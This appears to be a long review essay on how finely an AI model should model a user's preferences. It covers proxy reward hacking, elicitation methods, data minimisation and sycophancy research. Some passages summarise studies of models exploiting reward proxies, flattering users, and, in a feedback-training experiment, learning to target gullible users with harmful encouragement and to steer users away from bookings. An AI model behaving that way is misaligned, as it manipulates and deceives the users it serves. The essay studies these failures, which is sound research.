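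Such penalties can also fail in practice. When Tien and colleagues penalised a robot for straying from the behaviour in its training data, performance got even worse. The penalty was itself a learned score, so the robot could exploit it too.

### Evidence from language models

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in language models. Early in training, a higher proxy reward goes with better replies. Later, as the replies become less familiar, the score starts to depend mostly on superficial features that merely accompany quality.

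A broader proxy seems to reduce the problem but not remove it. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) trained language models to stop revealing information about chosen subjects while remaining useful. The narrowest reward checked for forbidden wording, and a model could evade this check with an alias or a paraphrase. A broader reward used another language model to grade replies against several criteria. It gave higher scores to replies that leaked little on separate tests, but it was still sensitive to criteria the designers had left out.

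Limiting one method of optimisation may not be enough either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness. With such a scorer, training can make a model wordier, choosing the best of several replies can favour the longest, and automatic prompt-writing can add an instruction to elaborate. An assistant that never retrains on Ruth's proxy could still exploit the proxy's errors by picking the highest-scoring of many replies.

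Test accuracy is not a reliable guide to how much optimisation a proxy can withstand. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), like Rezk and colleagues, found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the behaviour it produced. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a chatbot extremely slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and if likely replies get almost identical scores, the chatbot has little to learn from. A less accurate model with wider gaps between scores can improve the chatbot faster, at least until the model's errors outweigh this advantage.

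Current proxies for people's ratings of personalised replies are weak. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), several small reward models trained to predict these ratings had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the actual ratings. Much larger language models used as judges did about as well. Trained human raters agreed with one another only moderately, so noise may partly explain the weak correlation.

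The safe amount of optimisation for such a proxy depends on its worst errors. If ratings and scores jointly followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.3, picking the highest-scoring of 16 replies would raise the true rating by about half a standard deviation, and searching more replies would raise it further. But if a few bad replies get very high scores, as reply C does, a wide search will find them. An assistant with a model this weak could still help Ruth choose among a few familiar dinners, but it would have little basis for inventing a new one.

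## How much is it worth asking to get a finer model?

An assistant with a weak model of Ruth can improve it by asking her questions. But each question takes her time, and a finer model has more unknowns to ask about. The assistant therefore needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking and when to stop.

### The value of a question

Suppose the assistant has to choose between curry and fish pie for Ruth's dinner and is 60% confident that she would prefer the curry. The dinner she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. If the assistant serves curry without asking, the expected value is 0.6. If it asks first and she answers correctly, it will serve the dinner she prefers, for a value of 1. Asking is therefore worth 0.4.

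This gain is the expected value of information. For a question *q* with possible answers *a*, and options *x* with value *u*(*x*), it is

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\max_x E[u(x)\mid a]\;-\;\max_x E[u(x)]$$

The first term is the average value of the best choice after hearing the answer, and the second is the value of the best choice without it. If no answer would change the choice, the two terms are equal and the question is worth nothing, however much the answer would reveal about Ruth. For example, the assistant gains nothing by asking how spicy she likes Chinese food if the only restaurant open tonight is Italian.

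The question is worth less if Ruth answers carelessly. If she answers correctly 90% of the time, the assistant should follow her answer, and the question is worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If she answers correctly only 60% of the time, following her answer is no better than serving the curry without asking, so the question is worth nothing.

The assistant should stop asking when the burden of any further question would outweigh its value. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* notes that an assistant can safely ignore even relevant information if the burden of getting it outweighs its value. Suppose an interruption lowers Ruth's utility by 0.05. The assistant should ask if it is 60% confident about the curry, but not if it is 97% confident, because even a decisive answer would then be worth only 0.03. If the same answer would settle 50 future dinners, though, it would be worth up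 to 1.5.

An assistant that considers only one question at a time can stop too soon. If it is 60% confident and Ruth's answers are right 60% of the time, one answer is worth nothing. But two independent answers are worth 0.048 together, because the assistant should switch to fish pie if both favour it. Working out the value of every possible sequence of questions usually takes too much computation, so most systems run this risk.

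### A few questions about a medical decision

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), Chajewska, Koller and Parr applied this method to prenatal testing. A pregnant woman could have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, or neither, and then had to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests increased the risk of miscarriage, and the riskier one was more accurate and available earlier. Doctors had often recommended testing to every woman over 35, but the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

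The model had 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one. Chajewska and colleagues started from the values that other women had given in an earlier study, much as partial pooling starts from a group average. Each question offered a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble that gave the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best 1, a woman who prefers the certain outcome must value it above *p*.

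After each answer, the system updated its estimates and picked the question with the highest value of information. It stopped when the expected loss from acting immediately fell below a threshold. This rule is sensible because further questions can't be worth more than that expected loss.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the system on 51 women's recorded values. The averages in the table vary with the mother's age.

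| Threshold | Average number of questions | Most questions | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Tighter | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

A few questions were enough for most women because the system had to identify only the best course of action, not all 108 values. But someone with unusual values can still lose a lot when the average loss is low. With the looser threshold, one woman's loss was 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the worst and best outcomes.

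The questions were also fairly easy. The older method repeats a question about the same outcome with different probabilities until the person can't choose, and people make the most mistakes at that point. The system's questions were usually well away from it. However, the test used recorded values, so it doesn't show how well the system would work with women who answered inconsistently.

### Guarding against the worst case

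An assistant may not know how common different tastes are. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, need only upper and lower limits on what each option could be worth. For each option, the assistant calculates the most that the person could lose by getting it instead of the best alternative:

$$\text{MR}(x) = \max_{u \in U}\,\max_{x'}\,[\,u(x') - u(x)\,]$$

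Here *U* is the set of reward functions that fit the person's answers so far. The assistant chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, a rule called minimax regret.

Suppose Ruth's answers so far leave the ranges in the second column of the table. The curry could be worth as little as 4 while the fish pie is worth 7, so the most she could lose by getting the curry (its maximum regret) is 3. The last two columns show how the maximum regrets change if the assistant asks whether the curry is worth more than 6.5, the middle of its range.

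| Dinner | Possible value | Maximum regret now | If she answers yes | If she answers no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 4 to 9 | 7 − 4 = **3** | 7 − 6.5 = **0.5** | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Fish pie | 5 to 7 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 6.5 − 5 = **1.5** |
| Pasta | 0 to 6 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 7 − 0 = 7 |

Either answer reduces the most Ruth could lose, her maximum regret, from 3 to either 0.5 or 1.5. The pasta has the widest range of possible values, but asking whether it is worth more than 3 would leave the maximum regret at 3 whatever she answered. The assistant can stop asking once the maximum regret is low enough.

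Boutilier and colleagues tested several ways of choosing questions on a simulated car-rental service with 150 unknown quantities. The best method asked only about the current choice and the option that could make the customer regret it most. On average, 80 questions reduced the maximum regret from 18% of the best achievable value to under 2%, and 160 reduced it to almost zero. Always asking about the quantity with the widest range worked much worse, partly because it wasted questions on cars that the service didn't offer.

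Few people would answer 80 questions to rent a car, although Boutilier and colleagues consider that many reasonable when the stakes are high. Their simulated customers never answered incorrectly. An incorrect answer would rule out the customer's true reward function, so the guaranteed limit on regret would no longer hold.

Minimax regret guarantees a limit on each person's loss, while the prenatal system controlled only the average loss. This makes the assistant cautious, because a very unlikely reward function has as much influence as a likely one. If the designer has good data on other people's tastes, using it should let the assistant ask fewer questions.

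### Asking about parts of a dinner

Both methods need fewer questions if the assistant can value each part of an option separately. Suppose dinners have five attributes with three levels each, such as a low, medium or high price, which makes 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible dinners. If the worst dinner counts as 0, an assistant that assumes no structure has to learn 242 values. If the attributes contribute independently, it has to learn only ten, two for each attribute: its weight, and where its middle level falls between its worst and best.

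*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* explains how to ask for these ten values. To find the value of a medium price, the assistant offers Ruth either a medium-priced dinner or a gamble between a cheap one and an expensive one, with everything else the same. If she likes both options equally when the chance of the cheap dinner is 70%, the medium price is 70% of the way from worst to best. She doesn't have to think about the other four attributes, and she needs to compare complete dinners only for the five weights.

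Generalised additive models let chosen groups of attributes interact. The table shows how many values each assumption leaves to learn.

| Assumption | Values to learn |
|---|---|
| All five attributes are independent | 10 |
| One pair interacts, such as drink and main ingredient | 14 |
| Every pair may interact | 50 |
| Any combination may have its own value | 242 |

The saving can lead to worse choices if the assumption is false. Suppose white wine with fish and red wine with vegetables are each worth 1 to Ruth, and the opposite pairings are worth 0. The additive model that best fits these values gives all four meals 0.5. An assistant using it would have to pick the wine at random and would lose half a point on average.

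The assistant can check for such an interaction by offering Ruth a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives her either fish with white wine or vegetables with red. The second gives her either fish with red or vegetables with white. Each main ingredient and each wine is equally likely in both tosses, so she would be indifferent if the attributes were independent. A clear preference for the first toss shows that they interact. Boutilier and colleagues assume that the designer already knows which attributes interact, and leave open how to find out.

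Interactions also make the questions harder to ask. If drink interacts with both the main ingredient and the dessert, many different sets of scores fit the same preferences, because raising a drink's scores in one pair and lowering them equally in the other leaves the totals unchanged. The assistant therefore has to hold the dessert constant when it asks about the main ingredient and drink, but it can leave out attributes that don't interact with either.

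CP-nets, the method behind the example of wine with soup, use no numbers. For each attribute, the person names the other attributes that affect their preference. They then rank the attribute's levels once for each combination of those other attributes' levels, with everything else equal. With five independent attributes, Ruth would give five rankings. If her preference for a drink depends on the main ingredient, she would give seven, because drink needs one ranking for each of the three main ingredients.

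These simple rankings don't settle trade-offs. Ruth may prefer cheap dinners to expensive ones and spicy dinners to mild ones. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, separate preferences like these identify the best and worst combinations but not the order of the two in between. If the cheap spicy dinner has sold out, the assistant can't tell whether to buy a cheap mild one or an expensive spicy one without asking another question.

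### Showing options instead of asking

People may find it easier to react to real options than to answer abstract questions. In example critiquing, the assistant shows some options, the person says what is wrong with them, and the assistant adds each criticism to its model. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) gives the example of a student looking for somewhere to live. She asks only for a low rent, but she would also like to live within ten minutes of the university and bring her own furniture.

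If the system asks whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment, she may say "apartment" because apartments are more often unfurnished, though she doesn't care about the type. Her answer would then steer the system away from the unfurnished studio that suits her best. A forced question can also create a preference on the spot, as in the research on constructed preferences, and the model then includes a preference she didn't have before. If the system shows her a furnished room instead, she can say she wants somewhere unfurnished.

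Showing several options can also make up for errors in the model, because the person can pick the best one. Viappiani and colleagues report that, if the error in each part of the model is limited, the chance that the list includes the person's favourite doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue. But that chance falls quickly as the model includes more preferences, so a list makes up for an inaccurate model only when the model is simple.

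The errors in a detailed model can add up. If the model scores each option separately on each preference, and each score can be wrong by 0.1, its estimate of the difference between two options can be off by up to 0.6 with three preferences and up to 2 with ten. With the larger error, many more options could be the true favourite. Adding rough guesses about Ruth's tastes may therefore make a short list of dinners less likely to include the one she wants.

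A list can also reveal preferences that the person hasn't mentioned. Someone who sees only three-kilogram laptops may never think to ask for a lighter one. Viappiani and colleagues therefore add suggestions, options that aren't the best under the current model but probably would be if the person stated one more preference. For the student, the unfurnished studio is a good suggestion. The apartment that differs most from the cheapest room is a poor suggestion, because cheaper options offer each of its advantages.

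In a study with 40 people, suggestions like these improved users' chances of finding their favourite option by up to 78%, with about the same effort. The researchers identified the favourites by having people review all the options afterwards and recording whether they changed their minds.

### Teaching the assistant a new attribute

Ruth's assistant may be unable to ask a useful question because its model has no attribute for what she cares about. The previous section described how a robot can detect this when no weights on its known attributes explain a person's correction. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for the robot to ask for the missing attribute.

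Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and its owner pushes the arm away. If the robot can't explain the push, it asks her to demonstrate the attribute it has missed. She places the arm above the laptop, where the problem is worst, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions. The robot assumes the attribute decreases along each path, apart from some noise, and trains a small neural network to give earlier positions higher scores than later ones. It then uses the original push to work out how much weight to give the new attribute.

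Each path provides a lot of information because every pair of positions on it is a comparison. Paths in the experiments averaged 39 positions, and a path of that length gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. Ordinary demonstrations of the whole task are less informative about the missing attribute because they mix up what matters with how much it matters.

Bobu and colleagues compared their method with a neural network that learned the reward function from demonstrations. In all three tasks, their method came closer to the true reward function, even though the demonstrations contained more data. Their method also improved steadily with more paths, while the network did not improve steadily with more demonstrations.

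Twelve people who were new to the method then taught a simulated robot three attributes, using ten paths for each. Reward functions built from their attributes were still more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations. However, most participants had technical backgrounds, an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights, and the researchers told participants which attributes to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

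*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to a robot that starts without any attributes. The person first teaches the robot the attributes one at a time, then shows it how to combine them, so the model gains detail where the person chooses to add it.

### Turning a few examples into a rule

An assistant can also ask fewer questions by generalising from a few answers, if it generalises to the right level. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that tidies rooms. A user might tell it to put yellow shirts and white socks in a drawer, but black and dark purple shirts in the closet. A language model summarises these examples as a rule: light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. The robot then uses the rule to place other objects.

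The researchers tested the method on 96 sets of preferences, with two examples for each drawer, shelf or other storage place. The table shows how often the language model chose the right place for objects that weren't among the examples.

| What the model used | Correct places |
|---|---|
| Common sense, with no examples | 45.6% |
| The examples | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
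| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Two older language models often produced summaries that just listed the objects in the examples. One of them placed 84.1% of those objects correctly but only 75.7% of new ones, because its rules were too specific.

Broad categories also made it easier for the robot to recognise objects. Its image classifier was right 95.5% of the time when choosing between the categories in the summary, such as clothing or fruit, but only 52.3% when choosing between the names of all the objects in the tests. A more detailed description of a preference helps little if the assistant can't recognise the details. In real rooms, the complete robot put away 85% of objects correctly.

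*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) tests the rules more carefully. A language model first completes a task using its current description of the user's preferences. If the result differs from what the user did, the model revises the description and tries again, up to three times. It also splits compound preferences into parts, so "write playfully and use emojis" becomes two rules. It then checks each part against several of the user's other examples and drops any part those examples don't support.

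The system scored 66.2 points higher than earlier methods in a simple game and 41.0 points higher in writing tasks. On this scale, 0 is the score with no information about the user and 100 is the score with the user's true preferences. Splitting the preferences didn't clearly improve the average quality of the writing, but it made the results more consistent between runs.

However, a simpler method that gave the language model the user's past writing and no rules did as well or better. The table shows how well the texts matched the users' preferences, from −2 for a clear contradiction to 2 for a clear match.

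| What the model used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | −1.49 | −1.07 |
| PREDICT's rules | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| Past examples | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Rules and examples | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| The user's true preferences | 1.68 | 1.84 |

These results seem to conflict with TidyBot's, where a rule worked much better than raw examples. This may be because a short sentence can describe where clothes go, while a format such as a screenplay is easier to show than to describe. Examples did best on preferences with a strong format, and rules did best on those about tone. The later study also used a more capable language model, which may have generalised from the examples without a written rule. Since the combination did best, an assistant has good reason to keep Ruth's past choices even after summarising them. But GPT-4o both inferred the rules and simulated the users in the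 writing tasks, and real people may be less consistent.

### When a language model should ask

A few examples often fit more than one rule. The user's four pieces of clothing also fit the rule that dark shirts go in the closet and everything else goes in the drawer. The two rules put black socks in different places, so a robot could choose between the rules by asking where black socks go. The answer is useful if there are black socks on the floor, but not today if there are only shirts.

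A language model can write such a question without a designer listing the attributes in advance. In PrefDisco, the model has to choose between asking and answering, as the prenatal system did after every reply. The prenatal system calculated its expected loss from a model of 108 outcomes, but a chatbot that writes free text has no list of outcomes, so it has to estimate whether the user's answer would change what it writes.

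The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of whether a language model asks the right amount. Even one question is unnecessary if every answer would lead to the same reply, but a sixth may be worth asking if it would change a medical decision. A better test would compare the model's replies with and without each answer, and check whether the person prefers the informed reply enough to justify the interruption.

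## What does a finer model cost the person it describes?

An assistant can refine its model of Ruth without asking her anything, by recording what she orders, reads and searches for. This saves her time but exposes more of her life to whoever holds the records. It also gives the assistant new ways to treat her badly. Tests of predictive accuracy don't measure either drawback.

### How much data is necessary?

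European law limits how much personal data a company may use. Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires such data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a specified purpose. In *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this principle, known as data minimisation, bars a social network from using all the data it has on someone for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. The GDPR may soon change, but the negotiating position that EU member states agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

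It is hard to say what personal data is "necessary" for a recommender, which can work without any but may work better with some. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, note that "improving user experience" is generally too vague to count as a purpose. They propose instead that the purpose be a measurable quality of recommendation, and that a company use no more data than it needs to reach that quality.

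They tested this on about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films. For 30% of these people, the recommender could use only a few randomly chosen ratings. The table shows how well it then ranked other films those people had rated, with a score of 1 for a perfect order. The nearest-neighbour method predicts a person's ratings from those of the 30 most similar users.

| Ratings used per person | Share withheld | Nearest neighbours | Matrix factorisation |
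|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.681 | 0.793 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| 7 | 90% | 0.743 | 0.794 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.762 | 0.793 |
| All available | 0% | 0.777 | 0.793 |

Matrix factorisation ranked films as well with one rating as with all of them, but that doesn't mean one rating is enough to know someone's taste. When Biega and colleagues removed the baselines, withholding data hurt the rankings more. The original model probably relied mostly on general opinion, so the extra ratings added little. It also still had the full records of the other 70% of users.

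Some individuals have large losses that the averages don't show. In Biega and colleagues' results, losses tended to be larger for people whose ratings the system had predicted well, contrary to their suggestion that people whom the system already serves badly lose the most.

In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) looked for the smallest part of each user's history that would keep 98% of the ranking quality for that user. Across three datasets of films and songs, a simple model needed 16% to 49% of the data and a more accurate one needed 49% to 67%. The more accurate model needed almost all of the data to keep 100% of the quality. The amount also varied widely between users with equally long histories, perhaps because some have more complex tastes.

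What data counts as necessary therefore depends on the model the company picks and how much quality it is willing to lose. On the Netflix data, the more accurate model scored 0.375 with half of the history, while the simple one scored only 0.324 with all of it. A better algorithm can substitute for more data. But Leysen and colleagues' best method for the stricter targets starts from the full history and removes items one at a time, so a company would still have to collect all the data before it could use less of it.

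### Letting the person choose the level of detail

*Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users decide how much detail to share. A browser extension records the pages a person visits. The person can then give an outside service the browsing history itself, keywords from it, or only categories from a fixed list. Keywords can include a place name or a medical condition, whereas categories are limited to those on the list.

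The researchers tested Puda with an AI travel planner and 20 fictional people, whose browsing histories came from volunteers playing the roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AI model that ran the planner, also scored the travel plans from 1 to 5.

| What the travel planner received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28 |
| Basic profile (name, age, date of birth, gender and address) | 3.30 |
| Profile and categories from a list of 26 | 3.73 |
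| Profile and categories from a list of 256 | 3.96 |
| Profile and categories from a list of 810 | 4.20 |
| Profile and keywords | 4.02–4.27 |
| Profile and browsing history | 4.27–4.32 |

Maeda and colleagues emphasise that the longest list of categories achieved 97.2% of the score for the full history. This overstates how well categories work, because even a plan based on nothing scored 2.28. The full history improved on the basic profile by 1.02 points, and the categories achieved 0.90 points of that improvement (88%), which is still a good result for such a coarse description.

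However, the AI judge was given the full browsing history, which probably raised its scores for plans based on that history, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average human score. The privacy gain is also smaller than it looks, because every option except "nothing" included the person's name and address. The travel planner received less information about the person, but in this test another company's cloud-based model still read the history to choose the categories.

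### Can the person read the model?

The GDPR also requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. Ruth can point out only the mistakes she can see. In the two-dimensional model of dinners, her tastes were the vector (1, −0.5). She couldn't tell from these numbers whether the assistant had misunderstood her, and a real model may have hundreds of dimensions that nobody can name. If the assistant instead stores the sentence "Ruth likes hot food and dislikes rich food", she can add that she makes an exception for puddings.

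A short text loses some information, as the value profiles of Sorensen and colleagues did, and a fixed list of categories loses more. If no category covers coriander, Ruth can't add it. But a vector that predicts slightly better may serve her worse over time if nobody can correct it.

Editing a profile is useful only if the edits change what the assistant recommends. If Ruth deletes a line but the assistant keeps her past orders, it may keep inferring the same taste from them. A developer can check for this by changing one line and seeing whether the recommendations that depend on it change while the others stay the same.

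### Memories that intrude

Many chatbots now condense past conversations into notes about the user, and some also draw on other records. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) report that Google's Gemini can use a person's entire web search history, and that the Meta AI app uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

An assistant with a detailed memory may use it when it shouldn't. If Ruth asks how to get a wine stain out of a tablecloth, she doesn't need to hear about her love of curry. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-personalisation and measures it with 1,700 test questions. Some have nothing to do with the user's interests, and others contain false claims related to those interests. The test also penalises an assistant for giving very similar replies to different questions. The table shows the results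 for GPT-4o-mini with four memory systems, where higher scores are better. The recall scores come from a separate test of how well the assistant remembered past conversations.

| Memory | Recall | Unrelated questions | Resisting false claims | Overall, avoiding over-personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.9 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Simple search of past conversations | 48.7 | 77.6 | 38.6 | 56.0 |
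| Mem0 | 6.1 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 56.8 | 38.0 | 37.8 | 40.5 |
| MEMOS | 77.9 | 42.7 | 39.2 | 41.9 |

The assistant without a memory scored almost perfectly on unrelated questions, as expected, because it had no facts about the user to bring up. The fall in resistance to false claims is more worrying, since remembering someone's hobbies shouldn't make an assistant worse at correcting their mistakes. MemU and MEMOS, which build a more elaborate picture of the user, recalled the most but over-personalised more than simple search did. Intrusion isn't just a side effect of good recall, since Mem0 recalled almost nothing and also did badly.

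Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems returned notes even when none were relevant. The language models then gave more than twice as much attention to the notes as to the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering out notes on other topics can't solve the whole problem, because some misleading notes closely resemble the question. The filters and summaries the researchers tried helped only partly, and often made the assistant worse at using memories when it should.

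### Telling people what they want to hear

Jain and colleagues studied flattery using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, making 90 requests each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from online posts. Readers of those posts had judged the writers to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic, or overly agreeable, if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered separately with no information about a student, with the student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

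| Model | Sycophantic replies with no information | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

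In the first three models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the detailed record it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profile, may be the cause. If so, a coarser description won't protect Ruth from flattery, and the notes that are easiest for her to read may do the most harm. Llama also became 15 points more sycophantic after conversations that contained nothing about the student, so part of its increase didn't come from information about the student.

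Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini moved their explanations of political topics closer to a student's own views only when the model could infer those views accurately.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for fictional users. Because people are often right, it counted agreement as inappropriate only when a claim called for correction or qualification. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The effect shrank to about 4 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message.

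### Learning whom to manipulate

The harm can be greater if a developer trains an assistant on its users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one set of conversations, these users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a minority who showed signs of being gullible or dependent gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to do it.

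Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose each user gives 1 point for the reply they like and −1 for the other. Giving everyone sensible advice scores 0.96 points on average (0.98 − 0.02), and encouraging everyone scores −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart scores 1 by giving each the reply it likes. That ability adds only 0.04 points, but it means the harmful behaviour is rewarded.

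Such behaviour is hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a task about booking tickets, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

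The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training can produce but doesn't measure how often that happens. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis of real votes gives some idea of how often people reward agreement. On Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply won 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one won 20%, with the rest tied. The gap widened to 23 points when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. But in another dataset, with raters from five countries, the less agreeable reply led by 2 points for the same kind of claim. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the incentive to flatter by changing whom they ask for ratings and how they ask.

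### The cost of being described too little

A coarse model has drawbacks for the person too. An assistant that knows nothing about Ruth's own tastes has to treat her like the average person or guess from facts such as her age and address. One of the fictional people in the Puda study was an 18-year-old woman from Chiba who liked K-pop. Given just the basic profile, the travel planner could have guessed her interests only from what it associated with young women from Chiba. Guessing this way is stereotyping, and it still requires personal data.

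Biega and colleagues point out that the law may sometimes call for more data. It requires personal data to be "adequate" as well as limited, and a system may need more data to be accurate and fair to underrepresented groups. For example, the users with rare preferences in PAFO could be worse off if they were described in less detail, since the common model predicted their choices worse than a coin toss.

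Better methods may reduce the amount of data that a person with unusual tastes has to provide. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a low-rank reward model that is trained by repeatedly adapting to one user from a few choices and then predicting that user's other choices. Training improves the starting weights for this adaptation and emphasizes the users whose choices are hardest to predict. A new user can then get a personal model from a few examples, but only because many earlier users provided data for the training.

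## Is any resolution the right one, or does it depend on the task?

The drawbacks of detail can be a good reason to give Ruth's assistant a coarser model than her data would support. But that leaves open whether one model describes what she wants correctly while the others only approximate it. Philosophers and AI researchers have tried to answer this by asking how well a model compresses her behaviour, which decisions the assistant has to make, what consistency requires, and how Ruth herself wants to be modelled. All four approaches are easier to apply to an assistant that only orders dinner than to one that may have to do anything she asks.

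### Preferences as patterns

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett (1991) uses grids of 900 black and white dots to explain what makes a pattern real. Copying a grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the grid shows five black bars with a few dots in the wrong colour, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if describing the data with it takes fewer bits than copying them, even if nobody has noticed it. When a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits, so the bars still count as real. When half are wrong, the list alone takes 900 bits, so they no longer do.

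Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in people's behavior. If we assume that someone sees a brick flying at them and doesn't want to be hit, we can easily predict that they will duck, while trying to predict it by tracing every signal through their nerves would be hopeless.

Dennett doesn't think any one model of Ruth has to be the best, even the one that compresses her behaviour most. Suppose Jones bets on some data using a simple pattern with many exceptions. Brown finds order in some of what Jones treats as noise, and bets using a more complicated pattern with fewer exceptions. Brown predicts better, but Jones works faster and places more bets, so both get rich. Two accounts of a person can differ even on whether she will kill herself, yet predict her equally well over the long run. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account describes her real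 beliefs, and the observer has to choose on practical grounds.

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about AI systems that learn human values, Steiner applies a similar measure to preferences. Steiner calls a preference competent if attributing it to someone helps predict their behavior across many situations. A person who wants two bananas rather than one at any time of day, whatever arguments they have just heard, competently prefers two. If their answer depends on which argument they heard first, the preference isn't competent, even if they report it sincerely. Steiner suggests scoring a whole model by the bits of prediction it provides minus the bits needed to describe it.

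That score depends on how many choices the model has to predict. Suppose the coarse model of Ruth's dinners, with 3 quantities, saves 0.2 bits per choice compared with guessing, and the middling model, with 20, saves 0.35. If each quantity uses up ½ log₂ *N* bits of that saving after *N* choices, then after 100 choices the coarse model is 10 bits ahead of guessing and the middling one is 31 bits behind. After 1,000 choices, the coarse model is 185 bits ahead and the middling one is 250 bits ahead. As with the diners split by riverbank, more data justifies a finer model of the same tastes.

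The comparison between the two models also depends on the language in which the designer describes them, as Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity does. A program written in one general-purpose programming language can be translated into any other, so switching languages changes a model's length by at most the length of a translator. But a translator could easily be longer than the 65 bits that separate the two models after 1,000 choices.

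Finally, the model that best compresses Ruth's behaviour might simulate her nervous system and contain no preferences. Steiner therefore compares only "agent-shaped" models, and admits that defining them is an unsolved problem. The definition also has to limit which actions count as available to the person. Some sequence of movements would presumably let Ruth cure cancer, but her failure to make them doesn't show that she is against curing it.

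Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's. If a pattern is really there in a physical system, a short program should be able to compute a faithful interpretation of the system as having that pattern. This test could exclude accounts of Ruth that need a long list of special cases. It probably wouldn't exclude the account that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this account is almost as simple as the natural one.

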